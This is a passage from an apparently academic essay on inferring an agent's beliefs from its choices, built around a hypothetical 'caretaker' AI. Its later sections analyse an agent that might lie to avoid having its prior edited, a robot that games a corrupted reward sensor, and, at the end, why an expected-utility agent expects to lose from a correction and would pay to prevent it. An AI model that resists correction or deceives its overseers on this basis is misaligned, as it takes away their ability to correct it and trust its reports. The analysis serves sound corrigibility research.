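Drèze, who published Aumann's letter to Savage, wants to observe the same person choosing under different probabilities. Suppose that swapping one bet for another would raise someone's utility by g₁ in state 1 and by g₂ in state 2. If state 1 has probability p, the expected gain is

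p × g₁ + (1 − p) × g₂

If the expected gain stays the same when the probability changes from p to q, then (p − q)(g₁ − g₂) = 0, so the gains in the two states, g₁ and g₂, are equal. An observer who finds such a pair of bets can identify payments worth the same in both states without knowing either probability. These payments can serve as a common unit for measuring belief.

Drèze's example is a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores as a storm builds. The storm may miss the boat, damage it slightly or break its mast, and taking on a volunteer crew would make a broken mast less likely. For simplicity, suppose the storm is certain to hit, and the mast has a 0.5 chance of breaking if he sails alone and 0.2 with a crew. Suppose also that an extra dollar adds 1 to his utility if the damage is slight and 2 if the mast breaks. A bet that pays $200 for slight damage and $100 for a broken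 mast then adds 200 to his expected utility whether he sails alone (0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 2 × 100) or with a crew (0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 2 × 100). If the payments were in any other ratio, the bet's value to him would depend on whether he took a crew.

The observer can detect whether the bet's value to the sailor depends on having a crew by letting him choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads means he sails alone with the bet, and tails means he sails with a crew and no bet. In the second, heads means he sails alone with no bet, and tails means he sails with a crew and the bet. He is indifferent between the two tosses only if the bet is worth the same to him either way.

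A crew can't affect whether the storm comes, but tomorrow's weather forecast will change how likely the sailor thinks the storm is. Drèze's method needs as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. With three states, the crew and the forecast provide enough sets only when combined.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, also combines actions with information. Before a cholesterol test, a patient plans which diet to follow and which insurance to buy after each possible result. Some insurance policies would exactly offset the effect of illness on the patient's welfare. Karni shows that an observer can identify these policies from the patient's preferences between plans and use them as the common unit.

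An earlier paper by the same economist specifies what the information has to do. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, considers every way of rescaling an agent's probabilities by a multiplier γ(θ) for each state θ. Under action a, the average multiplier is

Γ(a) = Σ γ(θ) × π(θ | a)

where π(θ | a) is the agent's probability for θ if it takes action a. For every rescaling in which the multipliers aren't all equal, some observation has to raise this average under one action without raising it under another. The caretaker's observations never change its probabilities, so they can't raise the average under any action, and Karni's condition fails.

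In many cases the agent also can't influence the states, and Drèze notes that this method covers only events the agent can affect. Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, conclude that observable choices don't identify the probabilities of someone who merely bets against nature. Even when the agent has influence, they find that choices identify the probabilities only partially unless the agent can shift them in every direction.

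Drèze's and Karni's bets also have to pay out according to the state, and nobody could settle a bet on which devices feel. But the caretaker doesn't need a payout, because it cares about the devices themselves. Suppose it could swap the insides of the red and blue devices, and was sure that feelings go with the insides, not the paint. If its prior that red feels is 0.6, the swap lowers that probability to 0.4. Powering red then has an expected utility of 4 and powering blue 4.8, so it switches to blue. If its prior is 0.4, the swap raises the probability to 0.6. Powering red then has an expected utility of 9 and powering blue about 2.1, so it stays with red. The caretaker's choice after the swap seems to reveal its prior, although nobody has learned which devices feel.

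But this only works if the caretakers' values are attached to the colours. The second caretaker might instead attach its value of 15 to whatever was originally inside the red devices. After the swap, powering blue would be worth 0.4 × 15 = 6 to it and powering red 0.6 × 5.33 = 3.2, so it would also switch to blue. So a caretaker that switches to blue could have either prior. Drèze rules out such cases by assuming that actions don't change what an outcome is worth in a given state, but warns that representations based on restrictive assumptions may have alternatives. Baccelli (2019) argues more generally that influence over events is not enough to identify beliefs.

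### Choices under better information

Drèze's observer knows how likely each forecast is. Lu's *Bayesian Identification* (2019) examines what an observer can learn from how often an agent chooses each option across many similar cases, such as job applications or loan requests, when the agent has private information about each case. If the observer knows how this information relates to the truth, the frequencies determine both the agent's beliefs and its state-dependent utilities. Otherwise the observer needs frequencies from two settings, with the agent strictly better informed in one of them. The method also requires that "signals affect beliefs but not tastes" (UC Irvine's 2016 announcement of Lu's talk, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*).

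To see how a frequency can reveal a belief, suppose that 80% of borrowers who will repay have good credit reports, compared with 40% of those who will default. A lender approves everyone with a good report and nobody else, which comes to half of all applicants. The probability p that an applicant will repay then satisfies

0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.5

so p is 0.25. This is the lender's own prior only if the lender expects good reports to be as common as they really are.

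In the caretaker's case, each signal is just as likely if red feels as if blue feels. The 0.8 and the 0.4 become the same number, so p drops out of the equation and can't be estimated from the frequencies. Giving the caretaker better instruments in a second setting wouldn't help either, because no signal carries information about which devices feel.

Tsakas objects, more practically, that Lu's method needs many independent cases, so it can't measure beliefs about a single event, such as one patient's recovery or the next presidential election. The caretaker has this problem too. It chooses every day, but every choice involves the same fact about which devices feel, so the choices aren't independent cases.

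### Questions about a proxy

Tsakas's own method uses the same equation as the lender example but gets the numbers by asking. In his example, the paralysed man whose wife was considering insurance takes part in a drug trial. He has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and otherwise gets a placebo, and his wife doesn't find out which. A researcher asks her how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. She answers 0.8 and 0.4. Since the overall chance of the drug is 0.5, she must give his recovery in the trial a probability of 0.25. This fixes her probability for every combination:

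| | Recovers | Remains paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

She thinks the placebo does nothing, so her belief about his chances without the drug is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10.

The drug is what Tsakas calls a proxy. The wife cares a great deal whether her husband recovers, but given either outcome, she has no reason to care which pill he took. The researcher rewards the accuracy of her first answer only if he recovers, and of her second only if he doesn't. Because each reward is paid in only one state, it doesn't matter that money is worth more to her in one state than in the other.

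If the researcher had asked her directly about his recovery and paid her for accuracy, her best strategy would have been to report her true odds of his recovery multiplied by the ratio of money's worth to her if he recovered to its worth if he didn't. Her indifference about the insurance policy suggested a probability of 0.90, assuming money was worth the same either way. If her real belief is 0.10, money must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. A real marriage like that is hard to imagine, but her insurance choices would look normal.

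The method requires a proxy that depends on the state, so that the wife's two answers differ. It also assumes that she has no stake in the proxy once the state is fixed, that she accepts the stated odds of 50%, and that her belief in some known circumstance, here the placebo, is the same as it would have been without the trial. Her choices can't confirm these three assumptions. Tsakas compares this to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an awkward assumption with one that is easier to defend. The replacement seems worthwhile in the wife's case.

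Tsakas also claims that a researcher can almost always construct a proxy. One way is to collect experts' predictions of whether the man will recover and put a green or red ball in an urn for each prediction. The researcher then adds meaningless balls, half green and half red, and draws one ball from the urn. The proxy is whether the drawn ball stands for a real prediction, and it works as long as the wife thinks the experts know something about whether he will recover.

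The caretaker can't think this about experts on which devices feel, because hearing their predictions would then count as evidence. The same goes for every other observable proxy, so its probability is the same whichever devices feel. Both answers are therefore equal, and the equation holds for any prior. A hidden proxy could depend on which devices feel, but then nobody would know its odds. Even if the two answers differed, the researcher couldn't tell which to reward.

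### Choices with stipulated probabilities

In an older group of methods, people say what they would choose in imaginary situations. Baccelli examines one by Karni and David Schmeidler, in which Mr Smith ranks lotteries over outcomes such as "£50 and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery states the chances of success and failure, so Smith's own estimate of those chances shouldn't affect his ranking. The ranking shows how much money is worth to him if the operation succeeds and if it fails, and dividing these values out of his ordinary bets leaves his beliefs.

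The Smith who would value money half as much if he were widowed is told to suppose that the operation has a 50% chance of success. He is then indifferent between £100 if it succeeds and £200 if it fails. The stated odds are even, so the difference between the amounts must come from what money is worth to him in each case. He is also indifferent between these two bets in real life, so his own odds must be even too. The decision theorist who saw only the real bets put the probability of failure at 1/3.

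Karni and Schmeidler, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, say the key element of their model is a person's ability to adjust their preferences when they get new information about the states. Tsakas's survey of the field includes several related approaches. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane let people compare lotteries in different states, and Karni has used preferences conditional on different events. Karni also proposed making the payments so large that a person's other stakes hardly matter. Real payments of that size would be ruinous, so in practice they too would have to be hypothetical.

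Baccelli points out that imagining different odds is not enough to identify Smith's beliefs uniquely. Smith must also compare lotteries with conflicting odds, such as "£100 and the operation has succeeded" and "£0 and the operation has failed". Nobody could face that choice, because his wife would have to be both certain to survive and certain to die.

Unlike the other methods, this one would work for the caretaker, provided the caretaker answered honestly. The installer could ask each caretaker what it would do if the probability that red feels were 0.4. The one with values of 10 and 8 would compare 0.4 × 10 = 4 with 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and answer "blue". The one with values of 15 and 5.33 would compare 0.4 × 15 = 6 with 0.6 × 5.33 ≈ 3.2 and answer "red".

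The installer could even calculate the prior. Either caretaker would, in real choices, give up the chance to power blue for anything better than a 53% chance of powering red, because 3.2/6 is about 0.53. If a caretaker's answers to hypothetical questions show that red and blue are worth 10 and 8 to it, its odds on red must be 6/10 to 3.2/8, or 3:2, which is a prior of 0.6. This method doesn't require a signal to arrive or anyone to settle a bet. But the installer can't create a situation in which the probability really is 0.4 and watch what the caretaker does, so the calculation depends on what the caretaker says it would do.

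### Evidence beyond choices

Baccelli argues that every complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way when the agent can't influence the relevant events. One reason is the result from the last section, that agents with different beliefs make the same choices if their utilities are suitably rescaled. Another is that someone's preferences may vary so much between states that they provide no common measure. Baccelli imagines a person for whom x pounds are worth x in one state, −x in another, √x in a third and −√x in a fourth. Baccelli knows of no theorem for deriving this person's probabilities from ordinary choices, and conjectures that Savage's framework can't handle the case.

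Baccelli is right that choices alone can't reveal an agent's beliefs, though they can if the observer already knows enough about the agent from other sources. Lu and Tsakas later published methods that work from choices, but both methods also rely on assumptions about the agent. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can't verify his main assumptions about the proxy, and the same seems true of Lu's assumption that signals don't affect tastes.

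Another method is to ask the agent what it believes. Economists have usually preferred to watch what people do, partly because they want to identify the beliefs that people are prepared to act on. Survey answers may not reveal those beliefs. Democrats and Republicans in the United States give very different answers to factual questions that touch on their parties, and some of them may be expressing support for their party rather than reporting what they believe.

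Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested this in two experiments that offered people small payments for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The second payment matters because someone who doesn't know the answer otherwise loses little by cheering. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 40 cents, for example, a person who wants the money will give an answer only if they are more than 40% sure of it. These payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the apparent gulf in beliefs "may be more illusory than real", and that Americans know little about politics but often realise it.

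Payment might also encourage people to guess what the researchers will mark as correct, so some of the change in answers could reflect what people thought would earn money. For questions about the future, Tsakas adds that paying partisans can distort their answers, since money may be worth more or less to them if their candidate loses. Still, the experiments are good evidence that unpaid answers can misstate what people believe.

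The researchers could reward correct answers because they knew them. The installer doesn't know which devices can feel, so rewarding the caretaker for agreeing with the installer would only reward it for guessing the installer's opinion.

The installer could test the caretaker's honesty on questions with checkable answers, and trust what it says about feelings if it does well. This is reasonable if the same process produces all its reports. But an agent that expects its answer to decide whether someone edits its prior has a reason to lie about that question in particular, and its later observations and actions may never expose the lie. Language models are also harder to test this way because training can change what a model says about itself.

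Inspecting the agent's internals looks more promising, because an artificial agent's workings are easier to examine than Mr Smith's. If the caretaker's program contains a table with 0.6 next to "red feels", the installer can read it. But the label alone doesn't prove much. The program multiplies 0.6 by 10 to decide where to send the power, and it would make the same decisions if its programmer had labelled the 0.6 a value and the 10 a weight.

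The 0.6 is a probability because of how the rest of the program uses it. The 0.6 and the probabilities of all rival hypotheses should add up to 1, and the program should raise the 0.6 in proportion when evidence rules out some third hypothesis. The program should also use the same number for new goals, such as placing the sticker. An installer who can read the program can check all this directly, along with whether the reward for the sticker is the same in both states.

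This works for a program that stores its beliefs and values separately. No programmer wrote such a table for a trained neural network, so an inspector would first have to find out whether any part of the network represents a probability that red feels. The inspector couldn't use the usual test, which is to watch how that part responds to evidence about whether red feels.

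## What evidence can and cannot revise

Most beliefs respond to evidence, and people who start with very different views usually end up close together once they have seen enough of it. Defenders of Bayesian reasoning often cite this convergence when critics complain that a prior is only somebody's opinion. If the same were true of the caretakers, nobody would need to edit their priors, because their beliefs would change enough as they saw more evidence.

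### Agreement about what comes next

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result of this kind in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains it with two agents who watch the same endless stream of data, one assigning probabilities P to what it might contain and the other Q. If Q gives probability 0 to every event to which P gives probability 0, the Q agent can be sure that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks towards zero. If the reverse also holds, both agents can be sure of this.

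For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time. One agent assigns the 70% bias a probability of 0.1 and another assigns it 0.9, so their probabilities of heads on the first toss are 0.34 and 0.66. Then 20 tosses produce 14 heads and 6 tails. Each head multiplies the odds of the 70% bias by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so both agents' odds grow by a factor of (7/3)⁸, or about 879. Their probabilities of heads on the next toss are now 0.696 and 0.700.

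If one agent had been certain of the 30% coin and the other of the 70% coin, they would never have agreed. Each would have thought any finite run of tosses was possible, but would have ruled out the long-run share of heads that the other was sure of.

P and Q are probabilities of observations, and this is why the theorem is no help with the caretakers. For a given course of action, a caretaker with a prior of p on red gives a stream of observations x the probability

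p × L(x | red feels) + (1 − p) × L(x | blue feels)

The two likelihoods are equal, so forecasts of observations do not depend on p. The caretakers with priors of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore make identical forecasts before the first day, but they will keep disagreeing about feelings for as long as they run.

### The part of a prior that data cannot reach

Statisticians call this problem a lack of identification. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) defines a quantity as identified if it is the same under any two observationally equivalent values of the unknown parameter. The set of devices that feel is not identified, because observationally equivalent values can differ on which devices it includes.

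Bayesians have disagreed about how much it matters when data can't identify a quantity. Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that this causes them no real difficulty, since anyone with a prior can always calculate a posterior. Joseph Kadane held that identification is "a property of the likelihood function" (quoted in San Martín and González, 2010, *Bayesian identifiability*), and so is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, wrote that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", meaning that for some quantities the posterior will simply be the prior. The calculation always works, as Lindley said, but a reader who sees only the posterior can't tell how much of it came from the data.

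Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, separate the two contributions. Let θ be the whole truth about some matter, and let φ be the part of it that determines the probabilities of the data. All the values of θ that share the same φ form an identified set, and no data can tell them apart. A prior on θ then has two components, a prior on φ and a prior on θ given φ. Data revise only the first:

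P(θ | data) = P(θ | φ) × P(φ | data)

The first factor on the right is the part of the prior that evidence cannot revise. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes how accumulating data identify the region that contains the truth, while the prior determines how probability is distributed within that region.

A variant of the caretaker's case illustrates both parts. Suppose that the devices that feel may be of one colour, both colours or neither, and that a meter shows how many colours have feeling devices but not which. The caretaker then observes only the sum of two values, one for each colour, where 1 means that devices of that colour feel and 0 means that they don't.

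| Which devices feel | Prior | After the meter shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6/12 | 0 |
| Red only | 3/12 | 3/5 |
| Blue only | 2/12 | 2/5 |
| Both | 1/12 | 0 |

Evidence can revise the probability of each total in this prior (6/12 for none, 5/12 for one and 1/12 for two), but not the 3:2 odds on red if the total is one. Once the meter shows 1, the caretaker is back in its original position, with a probability of 0.6 that red feels.

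The caretaker has learned only the total, even though its probability for red has risen from 1/3 to 0.6. A caretaker with the 3/12 and the 2/12 swapped would read the same meter and end up at 0.4. If in fact only the blue devices feel, a perfectly accurate reading has moved the first caretaker's belief about red further from the truth, and no later reading will bring it back. *On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models* shows more generally that an estimate of an unidentified quantity can end up worse than the prior estimate, even when the amount of data grows without limit.

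A statistician can fall for the same illusion. In *Unidentified*, a worked example for users of statistical software, two unknown numbers each have a prior standard deviation of 10, and the data measure only their sum. After the update, each has a standard deviation of 7.05, which an inexperienced user might report as a finding about each number. The sum and the difference of the two numbers each start with a variance of 200. The data reduce the sum's variance almost to zero and leave the difference's at 200. Each number is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, so its variance falls from 100 to about 50, and its standard deviation from 10 to about 7.

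Florens and Simoni point out that data can bear on an unidentified quantity whenever the prior links it to an identified one. Most evidence about feelings seems to work like this. Suppose a caretaker gives a device a 0.9 probability of feeling if its wiring has feedback loops and 0.2 if it doesn't, and thinks the red devices are equally likely to have loops or not. Its probability that the red devices feel is then 0.55. When it opens one and finds loops, that probability rises to 0.9. A second caretaker with the 0.9 and 0.2 swapped also starts at 0.55, but drops to 0.2 when it sees the same wiring. Both have responded correctly to good evidence, and they now disagree about whether the red devices feel. The evidence settled a question about wiring, but the link from wiring to feeling came from each caretaker's prior.

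### Answers that hold for every prior

If nobody can justify the unrevisable part of a prior, one option is to leave it out. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for φ and combine it with every possible prior for θ given φ. This produces a set of posteriors, and they propose reporting the lowest and highest probability of a hypothesis across that set. If the lowest probability that output falls after an economic shock is 60%, a reader knows that the probability is at least 60% whatever they assume about what the data can't settle.

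Before the meter reading, the probability that red feels is between 1/12 and 1/2, depending on how one divides the 5/12 probability that the total is one. After the meter shows 1, the probability that red feels can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the range has widened even though the caretaker now knows the total for certain.

Economic models are rarely as bad as this, but some come close. Giacomini and Kitagawa reanalysed a standard model of monetary policy and found that every 90% range they reported for its effects included zero. When researchers assumed only the signs of certain effects, the conventional results came largely from the unrevisable prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) mentions other applications in which much of the apparent information came from the unrevisable prior. In its own example of shocks to the oil supply,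 however, the data leave little unsettled, and the conventional and robust results are similar. An unrevisable prior therefore matters only to the extent that the data leave a question open, and in the original caretaker's case they leave it entirely open.

Unlike a researcher, who can publish a range, a caretaker has to send the power somewhere. If red's probability can be anything from 0 to 1, powering red is worth anything from 0 to 10 and powering blue anything from 0 to 8, so neither is clearly better. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) recommends a rule based on regret, which is how much worse an agent does than if it had known the truth. The rule takes the worst case over what the data can't settle and an average over what they can.

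The caretaker can't average over the possibilities, so it compares worst cases. Its regret is 8 if it powers red and blue feels, and 10 if it powers blue and red feels, so it powers red. If it may choose at random, it can do better by powering red on 5/9 of days. Its average regret is then about 4.4 a day whichever devices feel.

A caretaker that follows this rule has no prior of 0.6 for anyone to edit, which is attractive to someone who wants to correct the caretaker. But the rule still depends on the 10 and the 8 and on the list of hypotheses the caretaker considers possible. It also ignores any good reasons behind the prior, so a caretaker with excellent theoretical reasons to think that blue feels would still power red on most days.

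Giacomini and Kitagawa don't argue that people should use many priors instead of one. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) generalises their approach to other sets of priors, and a smaller set may be a sensible compromise. For example, the caretaker switches from red only if red's probability is below 4/9. If the people responsible for the caretaker could agree that the probability is between 0.5 and 0.7, every prior in that range would favour red, and they would have no reason to argue about the exact number.

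### Caring only about what could be tested

A more radical answer is to change what the agent cares about. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) starts from the fact that agents often pursue things they don't perceive. Someone in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa, for example, may never see the result. One can model this by making the reward depend on a hidden state of the world, but Kosoy shows that an agent may then be unable to learn what to do, even when it can't make irreversible mistakes.

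Her example has two hidden states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the agent has two actions. On one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad one, and on the other hypothesis the reverse is true. The best action depends on which hypothesis is true, but the agent receives the same observation whatever happens, so no experiment gives it any information about that. This is the caretaker's problem with the 10 and the 8 both replaced by 1.

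Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value under the agent's prior turns utility into effective utility. Kosoy agrees that this preserves the expected utility of every policy. But it doesn't preserve Bayesian regret, the gap between the agent's expected utility and that of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start.

The caretaker's expected utility is 6 a day. A reference agent that knows which devices feel would power those, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so the caretaker's ignorance gives it a regret of 3.2 a day. Now replace the hidden utilities with their expected values, 6 for powering red and 3.2 for powering blue. The reference agent gets 6 for powering red even when it knows that only blue feels, because it "still pretends not to know the true environment", in Kosoy's phrase, when it calculates the reward. It therefore powers red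 too, and the caretaker's regret is zero even though the caretaker still doesn't know which devices feel.

Learning theorists count a problem as learnable if some agent's average regret per step shrinks towards zero as it plans over longer periods. The caretaker's regret stays at 3.2 a day. Kosoy attributes this to a reward that is entirely unobservable, not just unseen, as if Alice cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence affected nothing else. She therefore defines rewards on what she calls instrumental states.

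An instrumental state describes how the world would respond to the agent from now on. It gives the probability of each observation after each possible next action, and likewise for every later action. Two situations are the same instrumental state if the world would respond identically to every policy in both. An instrumental reward function assigns each state a number and must be continuous and affine. Continuous means that differences appearing only in the very distant future can change the reward only very slightly. Affine means that a state indistinguishable from a lottery over other states has the average of their rewards.

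The second condition rules out some preferences it might seem to allow. Armstrong's agent, which may pull one of two levers, once, might want the levers' hidden results to match. It should then value a 50:50 lottery between "both would give A" and "both would give B" at 1, and a 50:50 lottery between "the first would give A and the second B" and the reverse at 0. But in both lotteries each lever gives A half the time, and the agent can pull only one, so the lotteries are the same instrumental state and no instrumental reward function can assign them different values.

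Kosoy proves that instrumental rewards are exactly the ones that an experiment can estimate. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score for what the agent saw along the way. The expected score of any experiment is an instrumental reward function. Conversely, every instrumental reward function has an experiment whose expected score equals the reward of the agent's starting state, though the score from a single run may be misleading.

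The experiment is allowed to set back the agent's work. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent that wants paperclips controls machinery inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery lurch and ruins whatever it has made, so the agent must look only occasionally. In another, a robot sorts gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It sees the colour of every ball, but must weigh some to learn how well it has sorted them.

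For cases like the robot's, where the agent sees the state but not its value, Kosoy bounds the regret of an agent that alternates between working and running the experiment. The bound requires that the experiments have a limited expected length and that the agent can't become permanently trapped. Under these conditions the agent can learn what it is working for. Rewards defined by observable consequences also keep their meaning when the agent replaces its world model.

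A rule that rewards may depend only on the instrumental state would forbid the original caretaker, because "red feels" and "blue feels" are the same instrumental state. It would still allow the simple machine, which has no beliefs about feelings but behaves the same way as the caretaker. The rule therefore helps with failures to learn but doesn't make the agent easier to redirect, since someone who favoured blue would have to edit the machine's preferences instead of its prior.

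### Goals the remedy rules out

Alice's donation passes the test because she could in principle travel to Africa and see how people were doing. Someone who leaves money to a charity in a will can't do that. States that differ only in what happens after the donor's last observation are the same instrumental state, so under the test the donor isn't allowed to care about the difference. This seems too strict, because a donor who chooses a charity on its record is behaving sensibly, even though nothing they observe could confirm the result.

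Robert Nozick's experience machine raises a similar difficulty. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. He thought people would have good reason to refuse, because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. If the machine is perfect and permanent, life inside it and the real life it imitates are the same instrumental state. An agent with instrumental rewards would be indifferent between them, and would choose the machine for any small improvement in its experiences.

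Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the agent's history as well as its present state, which she calls semi-instrumental. An agent with such a reward could value everything after climbing into the tank less because it remembers climbing in. This handles Nozick's case, in which people choose whether to enter, but not the case of someone who wonders whether they have always been in a tank. Kosoy also notes that this class is so broad that, for any policy, it contains a reward that makes that policy optimal whatever the prior.

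Her own hard case is a robot bodyguard that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. In her formalism, actions and observations go on forever, so she has to decide what the robot observes after it is destroyed. The simplest choice is a special observation, repeated forever. But then being destroyed is a single instrumental state with a single reward, whether or not the person survives. Suppose the robot gets 1 if it and the person both survive, and 0 if it survives alone. If destruction is worth 0, the robot has no reason to sacrifice itself, but if destruction is worth 0.5, the robot will step in front of the bullets even when this can't save anyone.

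Kosoy considers several solutions. One is to treat the destroyed robot as a ghost that keeps watching the world without affecting it. The reward could then depend on what happened to the person, but she calls this a very fragile construct. Another is to give up on learnability and ask only that the agent do its best according to its prior. Rewards could then differ between states that look the same to a destroyed robot, but this brings back the caretaker's problem.

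She prefers a third approach, in which the agent consults an external adviser about anything that might be irreversible. She thinks one could plausibly prove that such an agent learns, but leaves the proof to future work. If the adviser tried to shut the agent down, the agent would help, provided this fits with a reward it considers possible. The agent comes to act on the adviser's beliefs about irreversible outcomes. The adviser's prior has therefore replaced the robot's, but no evidence has settled what happens to the person after the robot is destroyed.

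### Agents that never run the test

Even when an experiment could reveal the truth, an agent's prior may lead it to expect a bad outcome from running it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) demonstrates this with AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI gives a positive prior probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, and chooses actions to maximise its expected future reward. Even with such a broad prior, AIXI may not recover from a bad starting point, because it may avoid the experiments that would correct its beliefs.

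Leike and Hutter take any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, and build a prior that makes AIXI stick to it. They add one environment to an ordinary prior. This environment behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, it goes to what they call hell, where the reward is always 0. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent gives this environment a weight of 10/11 and the ordinary prior 1/11. Deviating is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so the agent will follow the policy if it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

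While the agent obeys the policy, both parts of its prior predict the same observations, so the odds between them stay at 10:1. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. In one of their examples, the agent earns 1 for every binary digit it predicts correctly, but it sticks to a policy that gets only every third digit right. It earns 1/3 per digit on average, while guessing at random would earn 1/2.

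The merging theorem still applies to this agent because the true environment has a positive prior probability. The agent's forecasts of what it will see under its own policy therefore become accurate, and Leike and Hutter note that it also learns the true value of that policy, but it never learns the value of other policies. However, an agent that cares only about its next reward is not deterred by the prospect of hell later on, and in some environments where every mistake is reversible, an agent that looks further and further ahead learns to act optimally.

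The caretaker has no test to run, but a dogmatic agent could settle its question by disobeying once. Designers can force it to try. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. If the odds were 10:1 in favor of hell, the agent would pick another hypothesis about one time in 11, and might then disobey and discover that nothing terrible happens.

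Leike and Hutter are cautious about forced exploration because it requires an agent to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Sometimes the agent would be right, and an agent that tests every threat will eventually enter a real trap. Kosoy's bound avoids this problem by assuming there are no traps, but a dogmatic agent is almost certain that there is one, so it expects to do best by refusing the test.

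### Signals that may be wrong

The test can also fail because its result is unreliable. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose observed reward may differ from the true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

If any true reward and any pattern of corruption is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with one in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption offsets the change, so the agent observes the same signals in both.

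Suppose the robot spends each of 100 days either baking or standing in the shower, and both activities always give a reading of 1. In one world, a day of baking is really worth 1 and a day in the shower is worth 0. In the other, the values are reversed. A robot that knew which world it was in would earn 100. A robot that doesn't know, and bakes on k days, earns k in the first world and 100 − k in the second, so it earns 50 or less in at least one of them. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 50, and the worst policy's is 100.

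Everitt and colleagues concede that this is unsurprising, since they have allowed the signal to have no connection with the truth. Their next result is more worrying. A Bayesian agent that treats the signal only as evidence about the true reward can do almost as badly as possible even when only a few states are corrupt, the agent can move freely between states, and many states have high rewards. With ten states that might be corrupt, and only two that are, it can lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. After looking everywhere, it settles in the state that seems best given the signals, but in some world with the same signals, that state is one of the worst and another is worth 1.

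Regret here means regret in the worst world on the list. The theorem still allows an agent to do well on average if its prior rightly gives that world a tiny probability. But good performance then depends on the prior, because the signals are the same in either world.

Everitt and colleagues suggest solving this problem by letting agents learn the value of a state without being in it, such as from a human supervisor's actions or from stories. For example, an agent with two rooms to compare might read both rooms' values from inside each one, and both times get 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If at most one room corrupts its readings, at least one of these identical pairs is right, so both are. If the agent could read each room's value only from inside that room, it would get the same 0 and 1, but could rule out only that the true values were 1 and 0. More generally, an agent can learn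 the true rewards if it can check each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt. In the second case, it can take a majority vote.

This is a real advance for questions that a supervisor can answer, though the caretaker's isn't one of them.

The method also assumes a limit on corrupt states, and no reading can support that assumption. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without such assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in the same way. If the first room is better but both rooms corrupt their readings, the agent will become certain that the second is better. It will have followed the evidence correctly from a false assumption, and further readings from the two rooms will not correct the mistake.

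## Models of agents that can be modified: why a prior is worth defending

The caretaker will never see evidence that changes its prior of 0.6, so an installer who favours blue has to edit the prior directly. If the caretaker judges this edit by expected utility under its current beliefs, as it judges everything else, it will never expect the edit alone to improve the outcome, and will often expect it to make the outcome worse.

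### The cost of an edit

Write V_P(π) for the expected utility of a policy π, calculated with prior P. Let π_P be a policy that is best under P, and π_Q a policy that is best under some other prior Q. An agent with prior P follows π_P. If someone changes its prior to Q and leaves its utility function alone, it will follow π_Q instead. Judged by P, no available policy beats π_P, so

V_P(π_P) ≥ V_P(π_Q)

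The difference between the two sides is how much expected utility the agent thinks it would lose from the edit, and it is the most the agent would give up to prevent it. The argument assumes only that the agent wants whatever its utility function already assigns value to, not that it wants to survive, is attached to its beliefs or dislikes interference.

With a prior of 0.6, the caretaker values a day of powering red at 6 and a day of powering blue at 3.2, so it powers red. If the installer changes the prior to 0.3, the caretaker will value red at 3 and blue at 5.6, and will power blue. By its current prior, each of those days is worth only 3.2, so it expects to lose 2.8 a day from the edit. It would expect to lose the same amount from an edit to 0.4, which leads to the same choice. It would lose nothing from an edit to 0.5, because it would value red at 5 and blue at 4 and keep powering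 red.

The installer, whose probability for red is 0.4, thinks switching to blue is worth only 4.8 − 4 = 0.8 a day. The caretaker therefore has more at stake in the dispute than the installer.

The loss of 2.8 recurs every day the caretaker runs, because no observation will bring the edited caretaker back to red. If the caretaker gives each day 1% less weight than the day before, the total loss is 2.8/0.01, or 280.

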